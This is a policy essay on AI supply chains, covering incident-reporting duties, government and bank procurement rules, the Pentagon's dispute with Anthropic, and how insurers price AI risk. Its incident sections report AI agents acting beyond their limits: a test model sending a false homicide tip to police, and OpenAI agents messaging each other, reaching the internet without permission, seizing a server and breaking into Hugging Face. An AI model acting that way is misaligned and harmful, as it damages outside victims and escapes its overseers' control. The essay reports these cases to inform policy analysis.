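Suppose that in 2028 an ambulance service in Lyon uses AI software to rank emergency calls, and a caller dies after the software ranks the call too low. The service bought the software from a local IT firm. The software's supplier built it on a general-purpose model accessed through a reseller, and the model runs on rented chips in Johor. Under the AI Act, the ambulance service is a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

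| Party | What it probably knows | Its duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | The call, the ranking and the death | None under the Act |
| Ambulance service | The same, plus its own logs | Tell the supplier first, then the IT firm and the authority |
| Local IT firm | Who bought the software | Pass on any risk it learns of |
| Software supplier | How the software works, and whatever the service reports | Report to the authority within 10 days |
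| Reseller of model access | Which model really answered | Probably none |
| Model developer | The request and the answer, if it kept them | Report to the AI Office if its model poses systemic risk |
| Cloud provider in Johor | That its chips were busy | None |

The supplier's ten days begin when it becomes aware of the incident, so a dispatcher who blames the ambulance's late arrival on traffic can delay the start. The supplier then depends on the reseller to tell it which model was used. If the reseller had secretly substituted a cheaper model, the supplier would name the wrong one in its report, and the developer would search its records for a request it had never received. The reseller would know why the request was missing but would have a strong incentive not to say so.

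The reseller's legal position is uncertain. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) give software resellers as an example of the Act's "distributors", which have some duties. They also say that a company that only passes on access to an unmodified model is not a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own system. A broker that resells only chips supplies no AI system, so it would not be a distributor either.

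If the ambulance service ran a downloaded model on its own servers, the model's developer would learn of the death only if somebody told it, even if the developer had a duty to report serious incidents. The owner of the offshore chips in Johor has little to add about the death, but the main problem with such chips is that emergency services in Kuala Lumpur may be using the same model, and the rules in the table don't require French officials to warn them.

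In the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports from different companies. If the same model misjudged one call in each of ten cities, ten suppliers could each report correctly without anyone noticing the pattern.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model sent the police a false tip, which was marked as spam.

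Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police received the tip in July, but only Anthropic had the record that connected it to a test.

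Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on this and similar cases. The report describes their real-world impact as minimal and says that the company had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It doesn't name the agencies, partly because they asked Anthropic not to.

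None of the laws in the table clearly required Anthropic to tell anyone. Nobody was hurt, so the tip was at most a near miss, although detectives could have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person. A rule that covered near misses would have given Anthropic a deadline. But if the deadline was counted from when the company learned of the tip, and it didn't learn of it until October, it could have met the deadline without telling the police before then.

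### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected a break-in to part of its systems. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had already seen several warning signs. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, says an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led staff to one of the tests, but they decided to let it continue. Another alert on 5 July showed that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI shut the server down, told the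 software's maker about the flaw, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew then that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents. After a further alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face again. The companies compared their evidence and identified the agents as the intruders on 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day.

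The victim had told law enforcement about the attack by 16 July, and law enforcement could have learned its source from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Probably no incident law would have led to an earlier report. Nobody died or was injured, and California's deception clause excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour, so it is arguable whether the clause would cover a hacking test. The European Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, if it applied, would have started only when OpenAI learned that its models were involved.

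California eventually learned more by investigating. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The lawsuit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on SB 53. No court has yet tested these allegations, and the two totals may partly reflect different definitions of an incident. Even so, the gap suggests that public disclosures are a poor guide to how often these incidents happen.

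Developers can also overlook incidents in their own records. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its contractor Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for checking the network logs. A contractor that runs a test may be the first to notice a problem, but the laws in the table put the duty to report on the developer.

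### Who else could report

One proposal would require cloud providers to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident may be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build on a model. A general duty to report would achieve little in a case like the one in Lyon, because the cloud provider would not know that anyone had died. A more sensible rule would require a report when a provider finds that a customer's agents are attacking other systems or closes an account for that reason. Providers would still miss some cases. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used accounts at four other online services during the Hugging Face attack, and said it was notifying the owners itself.

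Another proposal is for whoever discovers an incident to notify the developer and the authority at the same time. The AI Act requires deployers to inform the supplier first, which gives the supplier a chance to explain the problem away. Simultaneous notice would be particularly useful when the victim does not know who the developer is. If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover of its server on 5 July, an authority that also had Hugging Face's report would have had two accounts of AI agents breaking into computer systems less than two weeks apart. The authority might have put the companies in touch before 20 July, provided that both reports contained enough technical detail to match. Matching the reports could not have prevented the attack, since Hugging Face reported the break-in only after it had happened.

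An early report also does not give officials the power to intervene. Perez observes that American state laws on AI require reports, assessments and disclosures but do not let officials order that a system be stopped. Officials could at least warn other possible victims.

Near misses are better suited to voluntary reports with legal protection, because a company can easily decide that nothing happened. Under international aviation rules, investigators examine near misses to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. India has also promised, in its guidelines for a national AI incident database, that reporting will carry no threat of penalty. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the company with the most to lose decides whether a near miss must be reported. A developer has to tell the AI Office about one only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event seriously undermines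 its case that the model is safe.

Protecting people who report incidents would probably bring in more cases from engineers and contractors, but it cannot replace compulsory reporting. A reseller that is secretly swapping models will not report itself, however strong the protection.

The most ambitious proposals concern incidents that cross borders. Gomez and colleagues at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation, and The Future Society, a policy non-profit, designed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. AI help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's parameters or a developer's loss of control over a model would qualify at once, even if no one had been harmed. Smaller incidents with a common cause would be counted together.

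The researchers tried the criteria on ten cases. Five qualified for an international response, two for an alert to other countries and three for neither. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers had classed as a near miss, so a system designed to catch near misses can still miss one. The researchers selected the cases themselves, so the exercise does not establish how often the criteria would work in practice.

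A cross-border body would need national reports, and few countries could supply them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A common form and a named contact in each country would be a more realistic start than a new international agency. In the ambulance case, that would be enough for French officials to warn Malaysia.

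### Too many reports, lawsuits and secrets

Companies could overwhelm an authority with trivial reports if the reporting trigger were too broad. After missing the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Its first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and a closer review found only the four incidents it already knew about. The example supports requiring companies to report confirmed events rather than automated alerts. Companies would not have to wait until someone is hurt to report a confirmed event.

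EU rules for banks and other financial firms offer a model. They use measurable triggers, such as a computer failure that affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts over 24 hours, and require firms to combine incidents with the same cause. An AI rule could require a brief report whenever an agent gains access to an outside system without permission. Both the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's four cases would have qualified. The false tip would not have, because anyone could fill in the police form. Regulators would therefore need a separate trigger for agents that deceive people outside a test.

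The objection about liability is harder to answer. A lawyer who has read California's complaint might well advise a company to write down less and investigate less thoroughly. The law could forbid courts to treat a prompt report as an admission of fault, while still letting victims sue over the harm and prove it with other evidence. The protection should end if the company reports late or leaves out something important. Otherwise a company could use a report to avoid the consequences of an incident it had hidden for months.

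Reports can also reveal trade secrets, or weaknesses that other attackers could use. Anthropic gave the risk of further attacks as a reason for withholding details about the affected websites. California already exempts incident reports from its public-records law. An authority could keep the full report confidential and publish a summary once the affected companies had fixed the problem. The summary would have to identify the model version and the type of failure so that an ambulance service in another city could tell whether its own software was affected.

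## What public and private buyers can find out

An ambulance service that reads about a fault in an AI model can act on the warning only if it knows which model its software uses. The best time to find out is before it signs the contract. A buyer needs no legal power to ask questions, because it can withhold its money until it gets answers. But only the company that wants the contract has a reason to answer, and that company may know little about its suppliers.

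### From questionnaires to exclusion

Suppose a hospital wants to buy scan-reading software from Tarn Diagnostics, the invented company in Lyon, which rents its chips through a chain of resellers. The hospital would probably start with a questionnaire about where Tarn processes scans, who else handles them and whether it uses them for training. The answers would be Tarn's own account, and any that were correct when given could go out of date. If the broker has told Tarn only that the chips are in "Asia-Pacific", even an honest answer could not be more specific.

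Certificates require an outside auditor. For a SOC 2 report, for instance, an accounting firm examines a company's security controls. The company may exclude its suppliers' controls from the examination (the "carve-out" method), in which case the hospital would have to ask for each supplier's report separately. An audit against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, checks whether a company has procedures for handling AI risks, but it does not establish that a particular model reads scans correctly.

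A contract can make Tarn's answers binding. Tarn might promise to keep scans in the EU, to give notice before it changes the model and to report a breach within a day. The hospital could sue Tarn for breaking these promises, but not the owner of a data centre in Johor, who has no contract with the hospital. Buyers try to address this with flow-down clauses, which oblige a supplier to put the same terms into its own subcontracts. The hospital then relies on each company in the chain to enforce the terms against its own subcontractors.

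The hospital could also negotiate a right to audit Tarn's records and premises. It would need someone who could interpret a computing cluster's logs, and Tarn could show it only the records Tarn controlled. The hospital could also exclude a class of suppliers, such as companies with owners in a certain country. That takes much less investigation than an audit, which explains much of its appeal.

### The rules for US federal buyers

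The US government spends enough to write its own terms. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued two memoranda on AI. One, on how agencies use AI, requires them to publish an inventory of their uses at least once a year and to give reasons when they waive the safeguards for "high-impact" systems, according to the National Law Review. The other, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), directs agencies buying AI to protect their data from unauthorised training and to require notice before a supplier adds new AI features. A third memorandum, from December 2025, directs agencies that buy large language models to obtain basic documentation, such as a summary of the model's uses and limits. All three apply to agencies, not suppliers, so a supplier has to provide only what its contract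 requires.

FedRAMP is the government's shared security check for cloud services. An independent assessor tests a service against a common list of controls, and agencies can then reuse the result. The check covers only security, so an authorised model may still give bad answers.

The newest rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and the final text in late September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a change to the agency's own buying rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. The clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and similar products that handle government data, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

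| Rule | Hosting location | Subcontractors | Incident notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memoranda | Agencies should favour AI developed and produced in the US; no fixed rule on servers | Left to each contract | Left to each contract |
| FedRAMP | No general US-only rule, though an agency can add one | The security file lists outside services that the product relies on | Within one hour, to affected agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency |
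| GSA clause | The June draft kept government data on agreed premises or authorised services | The clause's terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data | 72 hours for a material violation; 7 days for a change that weakens safeguards or accuracy |

GSA changed its position on subcontractors between June and September. The June draft had separate terms for a model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider. It also required the contractor to name every model it used and every company in those roles, by default within 120 days of starting work, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). These disclosures would have shown a federal agency much of its supply chain.

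PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called GSA's proposed terms for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Such a developer may never have dealt with the contractor that downloaded its model. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes Nvidia's Bruce Andrews, who wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause largely adopts that principle. It defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data, and calls for the contractor to use "best efforts" in vetting such firms. The contractor can use flow-down clauses, signed statements from subcontractors and records of its own checks to show compliance.

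Tying the clause's duties to the handling of government data makes sense for keeping secrets, but it is less suitable for detecting a bad model. If a contractor runs a downloaded copy of Llama on its own servers, Meta handles no government data, so the clause would not require Meta to tell the agency about a fault it discovered in the model.

The government can partly make up for this by testing. The final clause reserves its right to run automated assessments of a model's truthfulness, safety and bias, and to suspend the model at any time. These tests work no matter how many companies stand between the agency and the developer. They also address the risk, which GSA raised in its June questions to industry, that someone might covertly alter a model "without changing the contracting entity".

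The clause's privacy rules could make incidents harder to explain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June draft requires audit logs that record processing without capturing the data. An investigator with only such a log would know when a model ran but not what anyone had asked it.

### The EU's register of banks' technology suppliers

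The EU has gone further in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. Each contract must state the countries where the supplier provides the service and processes data, and the supplier must give notice before changing these locations. If a service supports a critical function, the firm must also have rights of access and audit, and its register must list the subcontractors whose failure would disrupt the service.

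The register ranks the companies in each supply chain. Suppose a bank in Milan buys fraud-detection software that runs on a large cloud, which leases space in a data centre. The software company has rank 1, the cloud rank 2 and the data centre's owner rank 3. Each has a standard identification number. If ten banks use ten different software companies that all run on the same cloud, no bank can tell this from its own register. A supervisor who combines the registers can, because the cloud's number appears at rank 2 in all of them.

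In 2024 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities ran a trial with about 1,000 volunteer firms, and only 6.5 per cent of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five, so many of the errors were probably easy to fix. Firms submitted their first compulsory registers in spring 2025. In November 2025 the authorities used them to designate 19 critical providers, judging how many firms relied on each one for important work and how easily those firms could switch.

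The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as Equinix and InterXion, which own data centres and rent out space in them. No specialist AI developer was on it. Banks may not yet have relied on such developers' models for critical functions, or they may have bought access to the models through Microsoft or Amazon, in which case the register would list the cloud company as the direct supplier. It is hard to tell which from the form, because it sorts technology services into 19 types and none is specific to AI.

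Designation lets the authorities demand documents from a provider, inspect its sites and recommend changes. If a provider withholds information, they can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it does so. They cannot order a provider to follow a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the provider.

The authorities drafted an article under DORA that would have made financial firms monitor the whole chain of subcontractors behind a critical service. The European Commission rejected it in January 2025 because it went beyond what the law authorised. Banks must still assess the risks of subcontracting, but largely through their direct suppliers. The completeness of a bank's register therefore depends on what those suppliers disclose, and supervisors can catch an omission mainly when another firm's register includes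 the missing company.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supported military operations. A complete register would not have revealed this use of engineers in China.

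The servers were in the United States, and Pentagon rules allowed access only to people with the right citizenship or residence. Microsoft met these rules by using "digital escorts", American staff with security clearances. An engineer abroad described the work a system needed, and the escort entered the commands. Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

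Microsoft replied that it had told the government about the escorts, that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it had other safeguards, including reviews of requests. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon in 2025. It described escorted access but did not mention China or foreign engineers. The arrangement created an opportunity for harm, but ProPublica did not find that anyone had used it to steal data or sabotage a system.

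Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. The Pentagon ordered an outside audit, and Congress banned such access in the defence law for 2026.

The Pentagon needed to ask who could change the system, from which country, and whether the person supervising them could recognise a harmful command. A buyer that asked only where the servers were would have received a correct and reassuring answer. A list of subcontractors might not have helped either, if the engineers worked for Microsoft itself. A hospital should ask the same three questions about any AI supplier with remote support staff.

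### Bills of materials, sovereignty scores and bans

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so a buyer such as an ambulance service could check in minutes whether a newly published flaw affects it. Versions for AI also list the model, its licence and the datasets used to develop it. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for these.

A supplier writes its own bill of materials, the list of a product's components, and can include only what it knows. A company that buys model access from a dishonest reseller would list the model it paid for, even if the reseller supplied a different one. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of digital products to draw up a bill of materials, but it only has to cover the top-level components. A bill of materials also doesn't normally include the chips, the data centre or the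 support staff.

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, from October 2025, addresses several of those omissions. The Commission wrote it for its own cloud purchase, worth up to €180 million. It grades bidders on eight subjects, including whether foreign law can reach the data, who can operate the service without outside help, and where the hardware and software come from. Bidders must reach a minimum level in each subject, and a weighted score then ranks those that qualify. Supply chain carries the most weight, at 20 per cent. A bidder can offset foreign chips with a good mark for local staff in the weighted score, so a buyer who mainly fears a foreign court order should look at the separate grades.

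GSA considered similar questions from the American side. Its March draft banned AI components from companies outside the United States. The June draft, as Letson and colleagues describe it, gave preference to models from American companies that no foreign government could compel to disclose data, and allowed incidental foreign components that added no security risk or foreign control. Because it answers to American courts, an American cloud company could satisfy GSA but lose marks in Brussels. Both judgments would be reasonable, since each buyer is asking which government could interfere with its data.

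*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA later eased the foreign-control terms for models whose code, training data and weights are all public, but not for open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen. That distinction is defensible because outsiders can inspect how a fully open model was built, but few of the most capable open models meet the standard.

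Outright bans are still common in defence. The Department of Defense's revised supply-chain rules, in *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, have a new part headed "Prohibited Sources". But enforcing a ban also requires information about what contractors use. Under a 2018 law against equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies, federal contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they use any. The rules define this as a search of information the contractor already has, and expressly do not require an audit. A contractor whose supplier had not disclosed the equipment could therefore comply and still have it.

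### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This was an unusual use of exclusion because the target was an American company whose model the military already used. According to The Next Web, the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and also told civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the split a "very public breakup". GSA released its first draft clause soon afterward.

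The government argued that Anthropic could influence how its models behaved and might do so during a military operation it disapproved of. A commander who depends on a model cannot plan around its maker's possible objections. Anthropic replied that it could not alter or switch off a model in the Pentagon's classified systems without the government's cooperation, and that the designation was punishment for stating its views in public.

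The Pentagon had relied on two laws. The first concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The second refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to a domestic supplier. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the designation under the first law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one, and accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

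The risk the majority accepted is real, but every developer that updates its models has some influence over them. If that influence alone justified a designation, the Pentagon would have had to designate Anthropic's competitors too. Anthropic differed because it had named uses it would not support. The finding therefore mainly reflects how well a supplier's conditions fit one buyer's plans, and how much that buyer trusts the supplier to keep to a contract. A hospital should not treat it as a measure of Claude's accuracy or Anthropic's protection against hackers, and might even prefer a supplier that refuses some customers' requests.

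A contract could address the same concern more directly. GSA's June draft would have barred a model from refusing to answer because of the contractor's own discretionary policies, but would not have forced the contractor to retrain it. A supplier that could not accept the term could decline the contract without facing a finding that might drive away its other customers.

### Buyers without bargaining power

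Most buyers cannot make a cloud company negotiate. A clinic with eight doctors accepts the standard terms by clicking a button, and those terms usually let the supplier change its models and subcontractors. GSA's clause overrides such click-through terms for federal purchases. If the clinic proposed a similar clause, the supplier would probably ignore it or offer a more expensive plan.

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers borrow the structure of GSA's clause, without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. Under that structure, a buyer gets notice that a model will change, early access to its successor and time to test it. A large hospital group might win these terms when it renews a contract. Small clinics would have a better chance if they bought together, or if a law required the terms for everyone. DORA has done this for audit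 rights in finance. A small credit institution can insist on an audit right because its supplier knows that every competitor must ask for one too. Audits are still expensive, so DORA lets firms share them.

A clinic can also test its software without anyone's permission. Suppose the software normally misreads one scan in ten, and each month a doctor checks 50 new scans against confirmed diagnoses. If the clinic investigates whenever it finds ten or more errors, it will raise a false alarm in about one month in 40. If the software switches to a model that makes twice as many errors, the clinic has a slightly better than even chance of noticing in the first month. It can then take the evidence to the supplier, although it may not learn whether the supplier or a reseller changed the model.

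## What insurers can find out

If a clinic's scan-reading software misses a tumour, the clinic will want its insurer to pay. The insurer set the premium months earlier, when it probably knew less about the software than the clinic did. The underwriter, who decides whether to insure a customer and on what terms, has to judge how often losses will happen, how large they will be, whether they will happen together, and what the customer does to prevent them.

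### Frequency, severity and precautions

Frequency only makes sense relative to an amount of activity. Car insurers can count miles. The closest equivalent for AI is the number of requests to a model or actions by an agent, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, and some co-authors work for established insurers and AI laboratories. Their pricing formula is

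premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year, one in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000. Expected claims are $200,000 a year. The underwriter might multiply that by 0.8 for good safeguards, by 1.5 because the agent works in healthcare, and by 1.25 because other customers could suffer the same failure at the same time. With a 10 per cent profit margin, the premium is about $333,000.

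If the agent runs on the customer's own chips, the insurer may have to trust the customer's figure of one million actions. If the true number is three million, the premium should be $1 million. Insurers commonly use revenue or headcount instead of the number of actions, which Trout and colleagues call crude. The probability of a loss also depends on the model. If a reseller switches to a cheaper model in March, an estimate based on January's tests no longer applies.

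Severity is hard to estimate even when the insurer knows the model. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot's false answer about refunds, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Testers can look for the worst thing a system will do, but their result holds only for the system they tested. An unknown supplier can also raise the insurer's net cost, because after paying a claim an insurer can often try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but only if it knows who that was.

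Underwriters mostly learn about precautions from questionnaires. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in London's insurance market in 2025 and concluded, in a passage CSIS quotes, that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI". A customer could honestly answer that its model's developer blocks dangerous requests without knowing that a reseller was sending those requests to a different model.

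### One hidden supplier behind 400 policies

Accumulation means that many policies are exposed to one cause of loss, so that claims arrive together. Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect ten claims, or $10 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far a year's total typically strays from the average, is

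√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 claims, or about $3 million.

Now suppose that 400 of the customers depend on the same supplier, and that it has a 1 per cent chance of failing and causing all 400 losses at once. Each policy is exactly as risky as before, so the expected total is still $10 million. But the standard deviation becomes

√(600 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 400² × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 39.9 claims, or about $40 million.

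Insurers must hold capital for bad years. A common standard, which EU rules use, is enough capital to cover claims in all but one year in 200.

| How the 1,000 policies are connected | Expected claims | Standard deviation | One-in-200-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | $10 million | $3 million | $19 million |
| 400 depend on four independent suppliers, 100 on each | $10 million | $20 million | $109 million |
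| 400 depend on one supplier | $10 million | $40 million | $406 million |

An insurer that asked every customer to name its supplier might collect four names and rely on the second row. But if all four suppliers were resellers renting chips in the same building in Johor, the third row would apply. A register like the one EU banks must keep could reveal the connection, but most of an insurer's customers don't have to keep one.

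The insurer would not see the connection in its own claims either. In 99 years out of 100 the supplier does not fail, and claims in those years average $6 million instead of the expected $10 million. The insurer might decide that it had chosen its customers well, and so cut its prices. There is about a 90 per cent chance that the supplier will not fail in the next ten years and the insurer will not discover its mistake in that time.

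Real portfolios are less extreme because a supplier's failure rarely causes every customer's maximum loss. Trout and colleagues note that most companies building on AI models keep a backup with another provider. But they also report that three developers supply over 80 per cent of the models businesses use, and three cloud companies supply about 60 per cent of the cloud services that AI agents run on.

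Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) cites a preliminary insured-loss estimate of $581 million for a 2025 cloud outage in Northern Virginia, without naming the estimator. The figure matches the top of a range that the modelling firm CyberCube published soon after the outage, which started at $38 million. The outage's location and duration were known, so the width of the range suggests that insurers know little about which customers depend on which data centres. The outage interrupted ordinary cloud services, so the estimate is a poor guide to what a faulty AI model would cost.

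### Exclusions and new policies

Most existing business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026, though AIUC sells the alternative, policies that cover AI explicitly. In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had suffered losses linked to AI.

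Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies on 1 January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions and that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of a plaintiff's allegation alone. A filing doesn't commit an insurer to use the wording, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

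A smaller group of insurers now covers AI explicitly. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber insurance in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. A business that only uses a service such as ChatGPT doesn't qualify. According to CSIS, this is because an underwriter can check how a customer manages its own model much more easily than it can check a model the customer cannot inspect.

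Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, published two relevant reports in 2026. One of them, Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, came out in March and examines the gap between AI risks and existing cover. According to Bolivar's summary in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, ordinary policies often don't address false outputs, discriminatory decisions or gradual declines in a model's accuracy. Businesses that use AI are left exposed because their suppliers' contracts limit what the suppliers must pay. Testudo, which helped produce the report, sells AI insurance and so has an interest in finding a gap.

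The second report, in June, concerned models that developers release only to selected users. It found that existing tests were not designed for underwriting and tend to measure a model's performance more than its behaviour in real use, according to *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026). Insurers without independent access may charge extra for their own uncertainty, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. A careful customer would then pay more because of what the insurer could not check.

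The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites, argue that fears about uninsurable AI are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyberattacks. The new policies partly support their argument. A limit of $50 million may be ample for a clinic, but it is small compared with the lawsuits facing the largest developers.

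### Matching 55 threats with 26 policies

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) is the most systematic survey of this market. It compares 55 threats, such as false outputs and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently used public documents to classify each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position.

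The researchers found no position for 969 combinations. Of the remaining 461, they classified 53 per cent as covered, 28 per cent as silent and 20 per cent as excluded. These are percentages of combinations, not of policies sold or money at risk. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, so they treat the 53 per cent as an upper limit. They were more cautious with exclusions, counting the Insurance Services Office's wording against only three threats, although a court could apply it to many more.

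Insurers don't necessarily cover the threats that cause the most trouble. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven insurance products covered "model drift", a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the study found no incidents of it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The mismatch suggests that insurers favour risks they can measure, since an insurer and its customer can agree on how to test a model's accuracy before they sign. However, drift may also be less likely to make the news.

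None of the products covered the combined losses that insurers would suffer if one widely used model failed. Leung and colleagues regard this as the only new insurability problem in their survey. They compare six remedies, ranging from contracts in which developers compensate their customers to a government guarantee. Investors could in principle take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers when a defined event occurs, but nobody has agreed on what that event would be. Three months of slightly worse medical advice from a model would be harder to date than an outage.

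### Pooled incidents, supplier data and logs

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers combine their claims data with public reports in a shared database, because no insurer has enough cases of its own. Governments would add a voluntary, anonymous reporting system for minor incidents and require disclosure of severe ones. Insurers hold details that official incident reports usually lack, especially what a failure cost. They have often kept such data to themselves, hoping to price better than their rivals. Trout and colleagues think this advantage will be short-lived for AI, because the technology changes so quickly that claims data will soon be out of date.

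As with official incident reports, nobody would notice a common cause unless each entry named the model and the host. Customers who knew only their reseller could not provide either name.

Under the second proposal, cloud companies and model developers would regularly send insurers data about customers' use, with as little extra work for the customer as possible. The data could include the model version, the number of requests, whether safety filters are on, and how often an agent takes high-impact actions such as moving money. This would replace a yearly questionnaire with ongoing monitoring, similar to a car insurer's tracking device. But a developer has no such data on a downloaded model, and for resold access it has only the reseller's account, so an independent check on customers' answers is hardest to get for those who would gain most from it.

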